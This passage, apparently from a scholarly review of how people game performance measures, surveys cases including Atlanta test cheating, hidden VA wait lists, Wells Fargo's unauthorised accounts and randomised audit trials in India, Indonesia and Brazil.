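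Eric Peterson and colleagues found in 1998 that deaths after bypass surgery among New York's elderly patients had fallen faster than in the country as a whole, and they found no sign that more patients had to leave the state for surgery. Their result and Dranove's can both be correct. Surgeons may have improved, and avoiding high-risk patients would also lower the death rate among those who had operations. The published rate could not show what happened to patients whom surgeons turned away.

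### Timing results in a job-training programme

From 1983 until the end of the 1990s, the US government paid about 600 local agencies to train poor and unemployed people under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA). Agencies could earn bonuses for meeting standards such as the share of trainees who had a job on the day they officially left the programme. The agency chose that day, which could be up to 90 days after the training finished.

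Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke showed in a 2004 article that agencies used this freedom. They tended to report trainees with jobs promptly and to hold back the others in case they found work. When the accounting year was about to end in June, what an agency did with trainees who were still jobless depended on how it stood against its standard. Suppose the standard is 60% and an agency has reported 100 trainees, 65 of them with jobs. It can report eight more without jobs and still pass, since 65 out of 108 is just over 60%, and those eight will not count against it next year. An agency that has only just reached 60% does better to wait until July to report them. Courty and Marschke also found evidence that this gaming made the training less effective.

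A bigger flaw was that, even with honest reporting, the measure was a poor guide to how much the training raised people's earnings. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants at 16 agencies either to the programme or to a comparison group that could not join it for 18 months. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith used this experiment to compare the performance measures with the earnings that training added, and reported in 2002 that the relationship was weak and sometimes negative.

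Whether someone has a job on the day they leave training does not show what the training achieved. This measure counts people as successes even if they would have found the same job anyway, and it counts people who went from almost no work to irregular work as failures if they are between jobs that day, though they may have gained a great deal. Agencies also had a reason to favour applicants who were easy to place, the creaming that Campbell described. But Heckman and colleagues found that this did little to raise or lower the programme's overall benefit, because the people with the best job prospects did not consistently gain more or less from training than the others. Even without gaming, therefore, the job records would have been accurate but only loosely related to the programme's goal.

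### Crimes that the police did not record

Campbell relied on fieldwork and anecdotes when he wrote about police under-recording. Inspectors in England and Wales have since measured it. In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime figures because it could not be confident that they were reliable. Later that year the national police inspectorate checked whether forces had recorded a sample of more than 10,000 reported crimes.

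Police forces had failed to record an estimated 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. Inspectors also examined 3,246 records that forces had cancelled on the grounds that no crime had taken place, and judged 664 of the cancellations, about a fifth, to be wrong.

Not all of this was gaming, since the inspectors blamed poor knowledge of the rules, heavy workloads and weak supervision as well as pressure to keep the figures down. The government had dropped its last national target for the police in 2010, although many forces still had local ones. A complaint that goes unrecorded because an officer is overworked looks the same in the records as one left out to protect the force's statistics. The 19% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on gaming through unrecorded complaints than as an estimate of it.

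Repeated inspection seems to have improved recording. By the early 2020s, inspectors estimated that forces were recording about 92% of reported crimes, up from about 80% in 2014. The statistics regulator acknowledged the improvement in a 2024 review, but the figures did not regain their quality mark. More accurate recording also made the police look worse. Recorded violence rose steeply after 2014, while the national crime survey, which asks households about their experiences, showed no similar rise. An evaluator who relied only on the police figures would have mistaken what was mainly a change in recording for a steep rise in violence.

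### Which features went with gaming and which with gains

The size of the stakes does not explain why some of these measures did more good than others. The four-hour limit saved lives even though it put managers' jobs at risk. Police forces were leaving a fifth of reported crimes out of their records four years after ministers dropped the last national target.

Measures tend to do more good when the easiest way to improve the score also helps the people the service is for. Waiting itself harms many emergency patients, so hospitals that hurried to meet the waiting-time limit often helped them somewhat, even when the motive was to avoid a fine. A surgeon who refuses to operate in order to improve a death rate does nothing for that patient. Judging a job programme by whether trainees have a job on a particular date falls somewhere in between, because trainees do want jobs, but the agency also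 gets credit for jobs they would have found anyway.

Family doctors, surgeons, ambulance services and police forces could all influence which cases entered their figures. The harm depended on what happened to the people left out. A patient whom a family doctor excluded from the score could still get care from the same practice, but a heart patient whom a surgeon avoided might go without an operation. A measure removes the reason to select cases if it covers everyone who could have needed the service, as Dranove and colleagues' measure did.

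Falsification seems to depend most on who controls the records. Nobody outside checked most of the entries made by ambulance services, police forces, the US veterans' hospitals that hid their waiting lists, or the Chinese cities that reported their own air quality. Emergency departments also kept their own records, but by 2011 many tracked each patient on screens that the whole department could see, which may be why Gruber and colleagues found so few altered times. The screens did not stop doctors from admitting patients just to end their recorded wait, because those admissions were real and correctly recorded.

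## What inquiries and surveys of insiders reveal

Records can show that somebody altered a figure, but rarely who wanted it altered or which colleagues knew. Official investigators can often find out, because they can read emails and question staff. But they usually arrive after a scandal has broken, so their findings, like Campbell's anecdotes, are weak evidence of how common gaming is elsewhere. Surveys partly make up for this because they include people nobody has accused.

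### Altered tests in Atlanta

In the 2000s, Atlanta's school district set yearly targets for every school, based mainly on how many pupils met or exceeded the standard on Georgia's state test. If a school met 70% of its targets, each employee received a bonus of $50 to $2,000. Staff at schools that fell short risked poor evaluations or dismissal. The superintendent, Beverly Hall, said she would replace principals who did not meet their targets within three years, and she replaced 90% of principals during her tenure.

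Wilson, Bowers and Hyde found cheating at 44 of the 56 schools they examined (*Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, 2011). They held 178 educators responsible, including some principals who they thought should have known, and 82 of the 178 confessed. Some teachers pointed to the right answers during the test, and others corrected the answer sheets afterwards. At one middle school, a teacher admitted opening the sealed test booklets with a razor blade, copying them and resealing the plastic with a lighter. The school's testing coordinator would not allow cheating, so the principal once took him out for a "retirement lunch" while teachers changed answers.

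The Atlanta Journal-Constitution had questioned the Atlanta district's sudden gains as early as 2001, and it published a statistical analysis of one school's scores in December 2008. A state agency then had the test company count answers that someone had changed from wrong to right. At 52 of Atlanta's 90 elementary and middle schools, more than a fifth of classes had suspiciously many such changes. The same was true of only 54 of about 1,800 schools in the rest of Georgia. The governor ordered the inquiry after rejecting the district's own investigation (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2011).

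One principal whom the investigators blamed for organised cheating moved in 2010 to a school without state monitors. The share of suspicious classes there rose from 4% to 19%. At his old school, which now had monitors, it fell from 41% to 5%. This suggests that individual leaders mattered as well as the district's targets, though the monitoring probably explains part of the difference.

A grand jury indicted Hall and 34 others in 2013. Hall denied wrongdoing and died before trial. In 2015 a jury convicted 11 of 12 other defendants. Some pupils had missed out on special help because their false scores were too high for them to qualify.

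### Hidden waits in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, aimed to see patients within 14 days. It counted existing patients' waits from the date they wanted to be seen, but new patients' waits from the day a clerk booked the appointment or put them on the electronic waiting list. Doctors' performance pay depended partly on how soon they had appointments free. The director of the Phoenix hospital system received a 1.5% pay rise and an award of $8,495 after reporting large improvements.

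*Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), the final report of the VA's inspector general, describes how clerks gamed the wait times of both existing and new patients. For existing patients, a clerk would find an open appointment, get the patient to accept it, and then enter that day as the one the patient had wanted, which made the recorded wait zero. Of 40 primary care schedulers and supervisors, 30 said they based the desired date on what was available. Clerks also kept new patients' requests on paper, sometimes for weeks, so that the official wait did not begin.

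For the VA OIG's interim report *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014), inspectors checked the records of 226 new patients. The official average wait was 24 days, but the true average was 115. At least a quarter of them had received some other care at the hospital system, such as in the emergency department.

Some of the reported improvement may have been real. The time until a doctor's third free appointment, a standard measure of access, fell for new patients from 231 days to 129 in late 2012, after doctors began moving distant bookings to earlier dates. It fell again in early 2013, from 111 days to 18, but by then clerks were holding back requests.

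The gaming became a national scandal in 2014, after a retired Phoenix doctor and other whistleblowers complained and Congress held a hearing. It should not have surprised the department, whose inspectors had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005. In 2010 a senior official had also circulated a memo listing many of the tricks.

The VA secretary resigned, and the department took back the director's pay raise and award and removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts. Inspectors reviewed the records of 3,409 patients and found that 28 had faced clinically significant delays. Six of the 28 had died, but the inspectors could not establish that the delays caused their deaths.

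### Unwanted accounts at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo judged branch staff largely by how many accounts and other products they sold. In early 2012, a banker could earn $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day and $800 for 13. Managers checked sales daily, and many employees feared they would lose their jobs if they missed their goals.

Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, describes how staff sold customers accounts they did not need and opened others without permission. Some staff held back accounts opened in December so they would count towards a January sales campaign.

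The bank tried to discourage worthless sales with a second measure, the share of new accounts that customers had put money into. From 2010, district managers could lose part of their bonus if this share fell below 85%. Some employees gamed this measure too, by moving customers' money into the new accounts or briefly depositing their own. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million accounts that staff might have opened without permission and funded in this way. Despite this gaming, the measure still gave the bank's leaders a warning they could have acted on, as the share of funded accounts fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

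The bank's own investigators had seen the problem much earlier. They counted 63 cases of "sales gaming" in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. The public learned of it from a newspaper investigation in 2013, and in 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with regulators and the city of Los Angeles. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of unauthorised accounts at up to 2.1 million. The board learned only from the settlement that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over its sales practices.

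The bank then abolished its branch sales goals, and its board cancelled or reclaimed more than $180 million of executives' pay. In the 2020 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the Department of Justice, the bank admitted misconduct and agreed to pay $3 billion.

Wells Fargo's independent directors mainly blamed the executives who ran the branches. The directors had a personal stake in the inquiry, however. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) points out that they published their findings two weeks before a shareholders' meeting, and that advisers had recommended voting against all four directors in charge of the inquiry at that meeting. But the bank's later admissions to prosecutors support the central finding that the misconduct was widespread and some senior leaders knew of it.

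### Padding the use of AI tools

Some employers have recently started tracking how much their staff use AI tools. Providers usually measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and often charge by the token. Amazon had a leaderboard that ranked employees by their use. Running up a high token count, which an employee could do by giving the tools unnecessary work, became known as "tokenmaxxing".

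Employers seem to have noticed because of the cost. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that spending rose without a similar rise in productivity. Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting employees' AI use. In October, Amazon was still telling staff not to pad their usage, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing" Padding Their Ai Usage* (2026).

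The evidence here is much weaker than in the other cases because no official inquiry has examined this one. A large bill could come from padding or from sincere experiments that failed, and these reports do not distinguish between the two.

### Pressure, silence and detection from outside

The three official inquiries examined organizations that had set targets without establishing that staff could meet them honestly. Atlanta based each grade's target on the results of the previous year's pupils, who might have been stronger. Cheating then made the next target harder to meet. Suppose 60% of pupils really pass, but a school reports 70% and receives a new target of 73%. If 60% still pass the next year, the school must invent 13 percentage points instead of 10. In Phoenix, demand for appointments exceeded supply, and the VA's 2014 national audit concluded that the 14-day target had not been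 attainable. At Wells Fargo, regional managers told their superiors that the sales goals were too high.

Supervisors also gained from the false figures. Hall received tens of thousands of dollars in bonuses over the years, and Wells Fargo promoted managers largely for their sales. For ordinary staff, investigators in Atlanta and at Wells Fargo concluded that fear mattered more than bonuses. This is plausible, because a bonus of a few hundred dollars is worth far less than a job, although people who have confessed have an obvious reason to blame pressure from above. If fear does matter more, field trials that offer teachers a bonus without threatening anyone may underestimate gaming in systems that punish failure.

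Direct orders to cheat were less common than hints. Phoenix supervisors told clerks to "fix" appointments with long waits, which could mean correcting a mistake or falsifying a date. The director had even told managers in 2012 to report anyone, herself included, who asked them to break the rules. Such ambiguity makes it hard to prove what leaders intended, and the Atlanta investigators could conclude only that Hall "knew or should have known" about the cheating.

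Staff who objected often achieved little. In Atlanta, a test monitor reported that teachers were pointing out answers, and an official told him to redo his forms without mentioning it. He was later reprimanded after passing on pupils' claims that another teacher had given them answers. In Phoenix, an analyst called it "unethical" to celebrate short waits while new patients spent weeks on a list, but managers went on reporting success. The evidence of retaliation is weaker in Phoenix, where inspectors received many complaints of bullying and reprisals but could not substantiate them.

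Reporters, state officials and whistleblowers exposed these cases, as outside researchers later did with Volkswagen's emissions. This does not prove that internal checks usually fail, because an organisation that catches gaming early and corrects it quietly seldom becomes the subject of a national inquiry.

### What executives say they would do

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at American companies, and interviewed 20 more. About 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Some of those cuts might be harmless, but 55% said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value. Only 8% said they would change their accounting assumptions.

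In the same survey, 78% of executives said they would give up value for smoother earnings, a figure that is often quoted. The question was about avoiding ups and downs, not about meeting a particular target. Most of the 78% would accept only a small sacrifice, and their answers don't show how often they had made one. The executives may also have been reluctant to admit to accounting tricks so soon after the collapse of the energy company Enron.

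People are less reluctant to report gaming when they are asked about others rather than themselves. In a 2013 article, Ilia Dichev, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal reported that chief financial officers estimated that about 20% of companies misrepresent their performance in any given period while staying within accounting rules. But such estimates are guesses, and one notorious company can influence many people's answers.

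### Rewarding researchers for honest answers

Academic psychologists need to publish, and journals tend to prefer clear, statistically significant results. Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) asked more than 2,000 academic psychologists whether they had ever used each of ten questionable research practices. The answers were anonymous, and the researchers promised some respondents that they would give more to charity if the answers were truthful.

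The researchers could not check individual answers, so they used a scoring method that Prelec had published in 2004. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Each psychologist estimated how many colleagues had used a practice and how many of those would admit it, which together give a predicted rate of admission. The main part of the score for an answer is

score = ln(actual share giving the answer / predicted share)

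If 40% say yes when people had predicted 25%, a yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. People who have done something tend to think it is more common than others do, so they expect the group to underestimate it. An honest yes is therefore their best answer.

| Practice admitted at least once | Ordinary survey | With the truth incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything the study measured | 63.4% | 66.5% |
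| Checking for significance before deciding to collect more data | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive made little difference to admissions of practices that many researchers thought acceptable, but it nearly tripled admissions of falsification. This suggests ordinary surveys miss much of the worst conduct, although the falsification figures are based on few people. The incentive also could not remove every reason to lie, because respondents had to trust the scoring and the promise of anonymity.

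Klaus Fiedler and Norbert Schwarz (2016) objected that some of the questions were ambiguous. A researcher might leave out a measurement for a good reason, such as a broken instrument. They also argued that the share of people who had *ever* used a practice doesn't show how common it is. If half of researchers each used a practice in one study out of 20, it would affect only 2.5% of studies. Fiedler and Schwarz reworded the questions for a survey of German psychologists, asked how often people used each practice, and found much lower rates.

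Gowri Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2022) protected respondents in another way, in a survey of more than 6,800 researchers in the Netherlands. For questions about fabrication and falsification they used *randomised response*, in which chance sometimes decides the answer, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true. In a simple version, a respondent rolls a die in private, says yes on a one, says no on a six and otherwise tells the truth. If 20% say yes, about 17 points come from people who rolled a one. The other 3 points come from the two-thirds who answered truthfully, so the true rate is about 5%. The Dutch survey estimated that around 4% of researchers had fabricated data in the previous three years, and a similar share had falsified it. Only about a fifth of those invited took part, and people with something to hide may have been less willing.

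Wording matters in surveys of health staff too. In its 2014 audit, the VA interviewed about 3,800 employees nationwide, and 13% of the scheduling staff said someone had instructed them to enter a date other than the one the patient wanted. In Phoenix, three-quarters of the schedulers and supervisors whom inspectors asked about this said they did it, but only a quarter said they had been taught to. Phoenix was probably worse than most hospitals, but asking only about instructions would also have missed many of the staff there who entered false dates.

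## Field trials of audits and independent measurement

Staff in Atlanta, in Phoenix and at Wells Fargo knew about false figures for years before outsiders proved them false. Regular audits are supposed to uncover such figures routinely, but some auditors gain by reporting that all is well. Economists have therefore tested whether audits reduce misreporting and what makes auditors truthful. One of the most informative trials took place among factories, mostly textile plants, in western India.

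### Auditors who depended on the polluters

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the readings. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for filing inaccurate reports. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so a reputation for leniency helped auditors win clients.

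*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at the same places, usually within a few weeks. These visits are called *back-checks*. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, while the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors also put 73% of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found only 19%. Some factories were far cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because inventing a figure just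 under the limit took less work than documenting a very low one.

### Changing who chose and paid the auditor

The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
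- engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning;
- in the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also back-checked some factories that were still under the old rules. The table gives approximate shares of all air and water readings, calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

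| Readings | Old rules, auditors | Old rules, back-checks | New rules, auditors | New rules, back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more violations under the new ones, so the drop was not simply a result of honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

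About six months after the last audit visit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than in the comparison group, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty comparison factories account for part of this difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine, since those factories had long records of violations.

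The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10% of cases where its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit. A factory slightly over the limit could therefore receive an accurate audit and carry on as before.

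### Why the parts of the package are hard to separate

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot show how much each change contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more factories. Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still accept a bribe if there were no back-checks. Without random assignment, lenient auditors would still attract more clients, even with back-checks.

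The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it began a year after the rest. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules fell during 2009, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. Nothing similar happened at the other factories. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, and the group of participating audit firms also changed that year.

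The evidence for back-checks is weaker. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at factories under the old rules, presumably because they realised that engineers might turn up there too.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken after two years if the engineers began colluding with the auditors.

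### Certain audits of Indonesian roads

Gujarat's regulator already had an audit of every eligible factory, at least on paper, and needed better ones. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether more audits would help in Indonesia. He studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with a government grant, typically about $8,800. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before building began, randomly chosen groups of villages learned that their projects were certain to be audited.

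Olken measured theft separately from the audits. Engineers dug ten holes in each road to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and workers about wages. The team also built four short test roads to learn how much material disappears without any theft. Olken calculated missing spending as the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the road should have cost.

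Missing spending averaged 27.7% in villages facing the usual risk of an audit and 19.2% where an audit was certain. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. Most of the audits took place after the engineers had measured the roads, so the expectation of an audit was enough to reduce theft.

Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing where everyone expected an audit. The deterrence formula depends on the chance of detection and punishment, which can be low even when an audit is certain. The auditors reported faults in 90% of villages, but mostly in the paperwork. For example, half the villages kept their expenditure ledger incorrectly, and 38% had not followed the rules for inviting bids. Such findings rarely proved theft. The auditors seem to have been reasonably competent and honest, because villages with better administrative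 scores also had less money missing.

The auditors did not examine who got jobs on the road. About 30% of surveyed households had someone in paid work on the project. In villages that were certain to be audited, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have such work, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. Officials may have been replacing stolen cash with favours to their families, or they may have hired people they trusted to build a better road. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because people with many other social ties did not gain in the same way, but considers the evidence inconclusive.

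Olken also tested a cheaper form of checking, by villagers. Handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money raised attendance by about 40% but had no clear effect on total missing spending. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers came to defend their own pay. Anonymous comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. Neighbourhood heads seem to have favoured people who would praise the project when they handed out the forms.

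Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the trial and found that the villagers' monitoring reduced missing spending where no audit was planned, but not where one was. If so, official audits partly replace local scrutiny, and an evaluator who uses both should not expect the full benefit of each.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery since 2003 to choose municipalities for audits of the federal money they spend. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors, whom the government hires through competitive examinations and pays well, spend a week or two checking accounts and inspecting public works. The lottery picked some municipalities more than once, so Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities in later rounds that had been audited before with those facing their first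 audit.

Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit. The programme as a whole may have reduced corruption by more, because this comparison measures only the added effect of a past audit. It leaves out any deterrence from the risk of a future audit, which was the same for both groups. Mayors also seem to have learned from news of audits elsewhere. In places with local media, each additional audited neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by about 7.5%.

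A more direct test of deterrence came in 2009, when the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Avis and colleagues report that the announcement raised the audit risk by about 20 percentage points and cut the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about a fifth.

The 8% figure depends on what the auditors found, so mayors who had learned to hide corruption would look more honest. Avis and colleagues tested for this and found no support for it, but they also found no fall in ordinary mismanagement. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied the effects of the same audits on appointed officials. They found improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. The audits may therefore have made mayors more cautious without changing much about the offices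 below them.

### Audits that punished the better procedure

In Chile, audits pushed officials away from open auctions, which the rules were meant to encourage. Public bodies can buy goods through an auction or, in some circumstances, directly from a supplier they choose. Auctions are more transparent, but they involve more steps for an auditor to check.

*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) compared public bodies just above and just below a cutoff that affected their chance of an audit. Audits led officials to use fewer auctions. Fewer suppliers competed, and small, local and existing suppliers became more likely to win. Auditors made more than twice as many checks on an auction as on a comparable direct contract and found about twice as many infractions.

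Suppose an official makes a mistake in 5% of steps, and an auditor can check 40 steps in an auction but only 20 in a direct contract. With equal care, the official can expect two infractions from the auction and one from the direct contract. According to the 2023 version of *Distortion by Audit*, procurement officers think the consequences of an infraction are severe, so it is understandable that they avoid auctions. The audit had in effect become a measure itself, and officials improved their results on it by choosing how to make purchases.

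Indonesia's auditors also focused on procedure, yet theft fell, perhaps because villagers had little freedom to choose a procedure with fewer checks. They could still give jobs to relatives, which the auditors ignored.

### Exams that schools could no longer control

An evaluator can stop the people being judged from producing the record, instead of checking it afterwards. New York did this by moving exam marking out of schools. Indonesia had a different problem, because pupils and teachers shared answers during the exam. Results affected admission to the next school and, until 2016, whether pupils could graduate. Schools were also under pressure to have every pupil pass.

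From 2015 the Indonesian government gradually moved its national exams for grades 9 and 12 onto computers. SMERU (2020), an Indonesian research institute, explains that the system draws questions from a central server so that each pupil gets a different version, which makes a shared answer sheet useless. *Using technology to prevent fraud in high stakes national school examinations*, by Berkhout, Pradhan and colleagues, used this gradual rollout to compare junior secondary schools before and after the change.

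An earlier version of the study, *From Cheating to Learning?*, reports that a school's average score fell by 0.4 SD when it switched to computer-based tests. That is larger than any of the effects of teacher bonuses in the field trials. Some pupils may have done worse because they were unused to computers, but scores fell further at schools whose earlier answers had looked suspicious, which suggests that cheating had inflated the earlier scores.

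Scores then recovered within two years. The study's title hints at a hopeful explanation, that pupils and teachers worked harder once they could no longer cheat. Growing familiarity with computers or new ways of cheating could also explain the recovery. Cheating is still possible in computer-based exams. The Jakarta Post's *State university entrance exam organizers vow to stamp out mass cheating* (2025) reports that organisers of a different computer-based exam, for university entrance, promised to refer serious cases of fraud to the police.

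### Retesting pupils in India

Scores can rise or fall after a reform for several reasons, so retesting the same pupils gives a more direct estimate of how false the original scores were. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh has tested more than 6 million pupils a year since 2011. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) compares pupils' official answers with their answers to the same questions on an independent test. Reported achievement was twice as high in the official data as on the independent test.

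Within the same schools, the gap was smaller in grades that used several versions of the test and outside markers. Those grades might differ in other ways, but the pattern fits the Indonesian and New York results. An earlier paper, *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh, 2020), found that the inflation was especially severe for the weakest pupils, so the official scores did not show which children most needed help.

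In another state, Andhra Pradesh, Singh (2024) tested tablet-based assessment as a remedy in an experiment covering more than 2,400 schools, reported in *Improving Administrative Data at Scale*. Results from paper tests supervised by teachers greatly exaggerated what pupils knew, while results from tablet tests closely matched those from independent retests. The exaggeration occurred in both private and government schools, even though little depended on the results. Low stakes alone therefore don't guarantee accurate figures when the people being judged also run the test. Singh also used the retests to check statistical methods of detecting cheating, like those used in Chicago, and concluded that officials could use these methods to monitor schools on a large scale.

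### Automatic air monitors in China

Chinese cities used to report their own air pollution to the central government, which judged local officials partly on air quality. In the early 2010s the central government introduced automatic monitors that sent it readings directly. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He and colleagues (2022) compared reported pollution in each city just before and after the switch. Reported levels of PM10, small inhalable particles, jumped by 35% and stayed higher.

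Real pollution is unlikely to have jumped on the day each monitor started. If it stayed the same, a true level of 135 had previously been reported as 100, about 26% too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose after the switch. The old figures had apparently misled not only the government but also residents, who relied on them to judge how much protection they needed.

### When checking works

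Independence has the most support across these studies, but Gujarat shows that a separate auditing firm is not enough to provide it. The deciding factor was whether the auditor's income depended on the factory's approval. The engineers who did the back-checks held a different class of certificate and could never work as auditors for the factories in the trial, so they had no future business there to protect. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the organisation under audit hired the auditor directly. They suggest that a regulator might assign financial auditors for several years at a time, because learning a company's books is expensive.

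Paying auditors well probably does little unless somebody also checks their work. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. In Gujarat, engineers rechecked only a fifth of the auditors' readings, yet most false reports of compliance disappeared under the full set of reforms. Rechecks can therefore be far fewer than the original checks, at least when auditors are also randomly assigned and centrally paid.

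Accurate audits also need consequences to reduce corruption. Avis and colleagues found that an earlier audit made legal action against a municipality's officials about 20% more likely, and they estimate from a model that 72% of the fall in corruption came from mayors' fear of legal action. That share depends on the model's assumptions, but audits in Indonesia also had the largest effect where officials had more to lose. When villages knew they would be audited, missing spending fell to an estimated 6% in those whose head faced re-election within two years.

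Heavier penalties can backfire if they fall on the wrong things, as they did when Chilean officials avoided auctions. An audit of outcomes is harder to pass with tidy paperwork. Olken's engineers could estimate how much rock was in a road even if the village hadn't kept its receipts, while the government's auditors mostly found faults in the records. Nobody tested whether villages would have stolen less if they had expected the auditors to dig up the road.

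## Comparisons of mixed assessments and human judgement

An auditor can confirm that a class's test results are genuine, but cannot tell whether its teacher neglected everything outside the test. Many evaluators therefore add more measures or ask an experienced person to observe and judge the work. School districts, banks, inspectorates and research funders have all tried such mixed assessments, with very uneven results.

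### What a second measure or a judge can add

Gaming one measure may leave signs in another. If a school's test scores rise sharply while classroom visitors see little except practice papers, the evaluator has reason to investigate. Combining measures can also make honest work more rewarding than shortcuts, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model.

A judge can use information that no formula includes. Nisar points out in *Subjectivity in Incentive Pay* that a supervisor can allow for a recession that hurts a manager's profits, or give more weight to a different task when conditions change. Gaming is also harder when people cannot predict exactly what the judge will notice.

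Several weak measures may each be open to gaming, and nobody can prove what weight each deserves. Ridgway doubted that adding measures would help. Human judges also have interests of their own. In a 1996 article, the economists Canice Prendergast and Robert Topel modelled supervisors who like some subordinates more than others and value the power to reward them. These supervisors' reports reflect affection as well as performance, so a firm may do better to base pay less on them and more on fixed rules. Workers also have a reason to seek the supervisor's favour instead of improving their work.

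Leniency may be a bigger problem than favouritism. Nisar notes that supervisors tend to give everybody similar ratings, because careful appraisal takes time away from better-rewarded work and disgruntled employees are unpleasant to deal with.

### Washington's teacher ratings

In 2009 the public schools of Washington, DC introduced a rating system called IMPACT. Dee and Wyckoff (2013), in *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, explain how it scored teachers whose pupils took the district's maths and reading tests:

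score = 100 × (0.50 × own pupils' progress + 0.35 × observed lessons + 0.10 × contribution to the school + 0.05 × whole school's progress)

Each part was scored from 1 to 4, and principals could deduct points for faults such as lateness. Only about 17% of general teachers had test results of this kind. For the rest, observed lessons made up 75% of the score, so human judgement decided most ratings. Each year, a principal or other school administrator usually observed three lessons, and a "master educator" from outside the school observed two. Teachers were given notice of only the first visit.

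Teachers who scored below 175 lost their jobs at once. Those who scored between 175 and 249 were rated "minimally effective" and lost their jobs if they did no better the next year. Teachers who scored 350 or more received a bonus of up to $25,000, and those who did so a second time received a permanent raise.

A teacher who scores 249 is probably much like one who scores 250, but only the first faces dismissal. Dee and Wyckoff therefore compared teachers on either side of the cutoffs. In the scheme's first year, the threat had no detectable effect on later performance. The second year's threat came as the district was dismissing its first group of teachers with two low ratings. It made teachers 11 percentage points more likely to leave, compared with a normal rate of about 20%. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the following year, or 0.27 SD. (This SD measures the spread of teachers'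 ratings, not of pupils' test scores.)

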